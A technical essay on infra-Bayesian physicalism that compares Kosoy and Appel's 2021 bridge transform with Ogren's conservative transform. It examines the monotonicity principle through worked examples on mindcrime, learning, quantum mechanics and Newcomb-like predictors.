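Kosoy and Appel considered nearly the same change in 2021. They described taking the hull of the maximal contributions, which is Definition 5 without the swaps, as an easy way to avoid the principle. They objected that it would break Propositions 2.9 and 2.10, under which extra information or detail only narrows what the agent considers possible. They expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn "in some way".

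Ogren confirms with a very small example that Proposition 2.9 fails. There is one program, which outputs 1 or 2, so Γ = {1, 2}. The world has only one possible physical state, so nothing in it can depend on the program. The hypothesis ⊤ contains every contribution, and Ξ contains only those that give no mass to output 2. Ξ is therefore a more informative version of ⊤.

| Hypothesis | Allowed by the 2021 transform | Allowed by the conservative transform |
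|---|---|---|
| ⊤ (output unknown) | either output, running or not | either output, not running |
| Ξ (output is 1) | output 1, running | output 1, running |

Under the conservative transform, an agent that knows nothing about the output is certain that the program is not running. Given the more informative hypothesis, it becomes certain that the program is running, which it had ruled out. Ogren observes that ⊤ should mean that anything is possible, but the transform turns it into certainty that computations and physics have no connection.

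If the loss is 1 when the program runs and 0 otherwise, the extra information raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 1. This could not happen under the 2021 transform, because a smaller set of possibilities never has a larger maximum.

Kosoy and Appel's account of manifest facts provides a partial defence. Once an agent learns an output, its own physical state depends on that output, so the program really is running. On this view, ⊤ and Ξ describe different worlds, not two stages of knowledge about the same world. But the defence doesn't fit Ogren's example, because a world with only one possible state cannot contain an agent whose state depends on what it has learned.

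A better definition would not avoid the problem, because Ogren's swap condition still requires known outputs to be manifest. The earlier argument about Proposition 2.9 then implies that an agent can rule out a program only if that proposition fails.

### Confident mistakes about missing detail

The lamp whose wiring depends on a coin flip shows that Proposition 2.10 fails too. Ogren's example does not test that proposition. A description without the coin makes the lamp look independent of program P, so the conservative transform implies that P is certainly not running. When the coin is added to the description, the transform instead implies that P is certainly running.

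This kind of mistake could undo some of the protection against mindcrime. Suppose an agent runs S and scrambles the output with a random key. If the agent's description of the world omits the key, the scrambled output looks the same whatever S outputs, and the agent concludes that S is not running. An agent with several theories would also give some probability to descriptions that include the key. How strongly it avoids running S would then depend on that probability.

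### What the failure could do to learning

Kosoy told Filan that an agent keeps looking for refinements of its hypotheses to test, because a refinement may let it reduce its loss. Under the 2021 transform, a refinement never raises a policy's worst-case loss. A rough hypothesis therefore gives an upper limit on the loss that still holds if the truth is more detailed.

The conservative transform can break this guarantee. Suppose the loss is 2 when P runs and 1 when it does not. The loss is then 1 under the description without the coin, but 2 under the true, more detailed description. An agent could choose a policy because of the lower figure, and it could never discover the mistake by watching the lamp.

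Only losses that break the monotonicity principle have this problem. Ogren does not state this, but it follows from Definition 5. If a loss is non-negative and obeys the principle, moving mass to a larger α or adding mass never lowers the expected loss, so the worst case in the 2021 transform can always be found at a maximal contribution. The conservative transform keeps every maximal contribution and adds nothing that the 2021 transform excludes, so each policy gets the same score under both transforms.

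For other losses, Kosoy thinks the old principle still describes a limit on learning. An agent can learn that a program P is running, but it can't confidently learn that P is not running. Suppose it gives equal probability to two theories. In one, nothing depends on P, and in the other, P affects a detail that the agent can never observe. Both theories predict the same observations, so the agent will always consider them equally likely. Any confidence that P is not running has to come from its prior.

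A regret bound would show how much this matters. Regret is the extra loss an agent suffers because it did not know the true hypothesis from the start, and a bound limits its size. Kosoy and Appel had proved no such bound for physicalist agents when Kosoy spoke to Filan in 2022. In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Ogren calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest remaining hole and leaves even a suitable definition of regret to future work. Kosoy and Appel's worry about learning remains plausible but unproved.

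Kosoy's "transcartesian" proposal would serve some users without changing the bridge transform. The AI treats its user as a privileged agent, and each hypothesis specifies how physical states correspond to the user's actions and observations. The loss depends on those actions and observations, so it need not obey the principle. However, the proposal brings back bridge rules, this time for the user, which makes the AI vulnerable to simulation hypotheses again. Kosoy replies that the user would find the same hypotheses convincing, so the AI and the user would still agree. But a simulator that could mislead both would still be dangerous.

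### Experiments that harm someone

Ogren adds that an agent's aversion to mindcrime may hinder learning. The simple guarantees that Kosoy expected apply to experiments that add almost no loss. Under the monotonicity principle, computational experiments add no mindcrime penalty. Without it, an agent that strongly prefers S not to run may never discover what S outputs, even if the answer would help many patients. Ogren suggests that the agent may need to tolerate some mindcrime, for example by ignoring it on a single trusted computer.

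Kosoy, who has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism, has sketched a way of learning that makes a similar exception. Kosoy does not expect agents to learn about the physical world in general, because it contains traps, or mistakes that cannot be undone. Learning about mathematics is safer if the agent has plenty of computing power and can ignore the side effects of using it. The sketch divides the agent into three parts:

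- The Simulator runs programs as experiments.
- The Learner chooses the experiments, reads the results and finally writes a program for the Controller.
- The Controller runs that program and acts in the outside world.

On average over longer and longer training periods, the Learner should do almost as well as if it had known the relevant mathematics. It may choose its experiments at random. If it tested programs on a predictable schedule, in the worst case they would behave differently in exactly the cases it tests.

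When this agent compares policies, it considers what the Controller would do and ignores the side effects of the Simulator's experiments, including mindcrime. Kosoy defends this with the fairness principle from decision theory, under which an agent's outcome in a problem should depend on its decisions and not on how it reaches them. That is reasonable when the side effect is a little electricity use, but much harder to accept when the agent's reasoning contains people. For example, an AI that tests treatments on simulated patients might do most of its simulating during training, when their suffering doesn't count.

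The exception could also spread beyond the trusted computer, because identical runs count only once. After the Simulator has run S, another run elsewhere leaves α unchanged. An agent whose loss depends on α then has no reason to avoid running S again after training. Neither Ogren nor Kosoy discusses this.

### Quantum mechanics and the lazy universe

Kosoy's account of quantum mechanics relied on the monotonicity principle. The Born rule gives the probability of each result of a measurement, but it gives no joint probabilities for measurements that cannot be made together. In Kosoy's hypothesis, every possible measurement has a result, with probabilities that follow the Born rule, and there is Knightian uncertainty about how the results are correlated. Kosoy told Filan that, because of the principle, the worst case is the correlation that makes the fewest computations run. Kosoy expected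 this to reproduce the usual predictions, with one copy of the agent in ordinary circumstances.

The later paper *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* shows that even a very simple model can contain more than one copy. An agent measures a qubit, a two-state quantum system, and sees 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then takes action a or b. A further measurement checks whether the agent and qubit together are in the state that "always a" would produce, the state that "always b" would produce, or neither.

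| Result of the further measurement | Always a | a after 0, b after 1 | b after 0, a after 1 | Always b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "always a" state | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| "always b" state | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Suppose the agent follows "always a", so the first result is certain. Each mixed policy gives that result a probability of only 1/4, so the swap test allows each of them in α for at most 1/4 of the mass. "Always b" cannot be in α. Therefore, α contains only "always a" for at least half of the mass, so the decisions after seeing 0 and after seeing 1 are both running. The hypothesis includes this measurement whether or not anyone performs it. The single-copy claim might still hold in the limit where the agent has many possible actions.

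*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also finds that the agent gives low-loss branches more weight than standard quantum mechanics does. The best achievable loss per unit of time is still the same under both in the long run, if the agent can get from any observed state to any other. A rule that averages over copies might reduce this optimism, but nobody has yet shown that it would recover the Born rule.

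These theorems concern only quantities that already satisfy the principle, so the two bridge transforms give the same values for any finite set of measurements. The theorems do not require every agent to obey the principle.

Dropping the principle requires changing the definition behind the theorems. The current definition applies the 2021 transform to every finite set of measurements and keeps only the contributions that appear in all the results. This works because adding measurements only narrows the belief (Proposition 2.10). Under the conservative transform, beliefs based on different measurements can contradict each other, as they do for the lamp with and without the coin. Keeping only the contributions they share could then leave nothing except the one with no mass. One possible repair is to take the limit of the worst-case losses as measurements are added, which gives the old values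 for losses that obey the principle.

For other losses, the universe isn't necessarily lazy even under the conservative transform. Suppose there are two lamps, each dark with probability 0.5 if P outputs 0 and 0.2 if P outputs 1, and the agent doesn't know how the lamps are correlated. Consider the case where P outputs 0.

| How the lamps are correlated | Largest mass on "not running" | Smallest probability that P runs |
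|---|---|---|
| they always match | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.3 |
| they never match | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.6 |

If the lamps always match, both are dark half the time and both are lit half the time. An output of 1 allows at most 0.2 of the mass on the state with both lamps dark, but all 0.5 on the state with both lit. If the lamps never match, exactly one lamp is dark in each of the two possible states, so an output of 1 allows at most 0.2 of the mass on each.

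The conservative transform takes the largest α separately for each correlation and leaves the correlation uncertain. An agent that wants P to run plans for a probability of 0.3, while one that wants P not to run must plan for at least 0.6. Kosoy's argument from a lazy universe applies only to the first agent. Ogren lists quantum mechanics without the monotonicity principle as a topic for further research.

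### Simulations that stop early

The principle also had a use in Newcomb-like problems, where a predictor simulates the agent before deciding what to do. Kosoy and Appel hoped that, under the best-off-copy rule, simulations that stop early would not affect the loss.

For example, suppose a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for a small payment. On tails, it simulates the agent being asked and gives the real agent a prize if the simulated one pays. The simulation ends after the decision. The agent's loss is 0.6 if it pays, 0.35 if it wins the prize and 0.5 otherwise, and later events cannot change these losses.

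| Policy | Heads | Tails, real copy | Tails, simulated copy | Expected loss, best-off copy | Expected loss, average over copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.5375 |
| refuse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A Cartesian agent would pay, because its expected loss is 0.475 if it pays and 0.5 if it refuses. An agent that counts only the best-off copy also pays. If the agent averages over copies, the simulated payment counts too, so it refuses.

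A designer who drops the principle can still use the best-off-copy loss, which obeys the principle and so gives the same scores under either transform. Dropping the principle also lets the designer average over copies, but then the designer needs another way to discount the predictor's simulations. Counting only copies that survive to the final step would work here if real lives continue beyond the decision, but it would bring back the motive to kill a copy that is doing badly.
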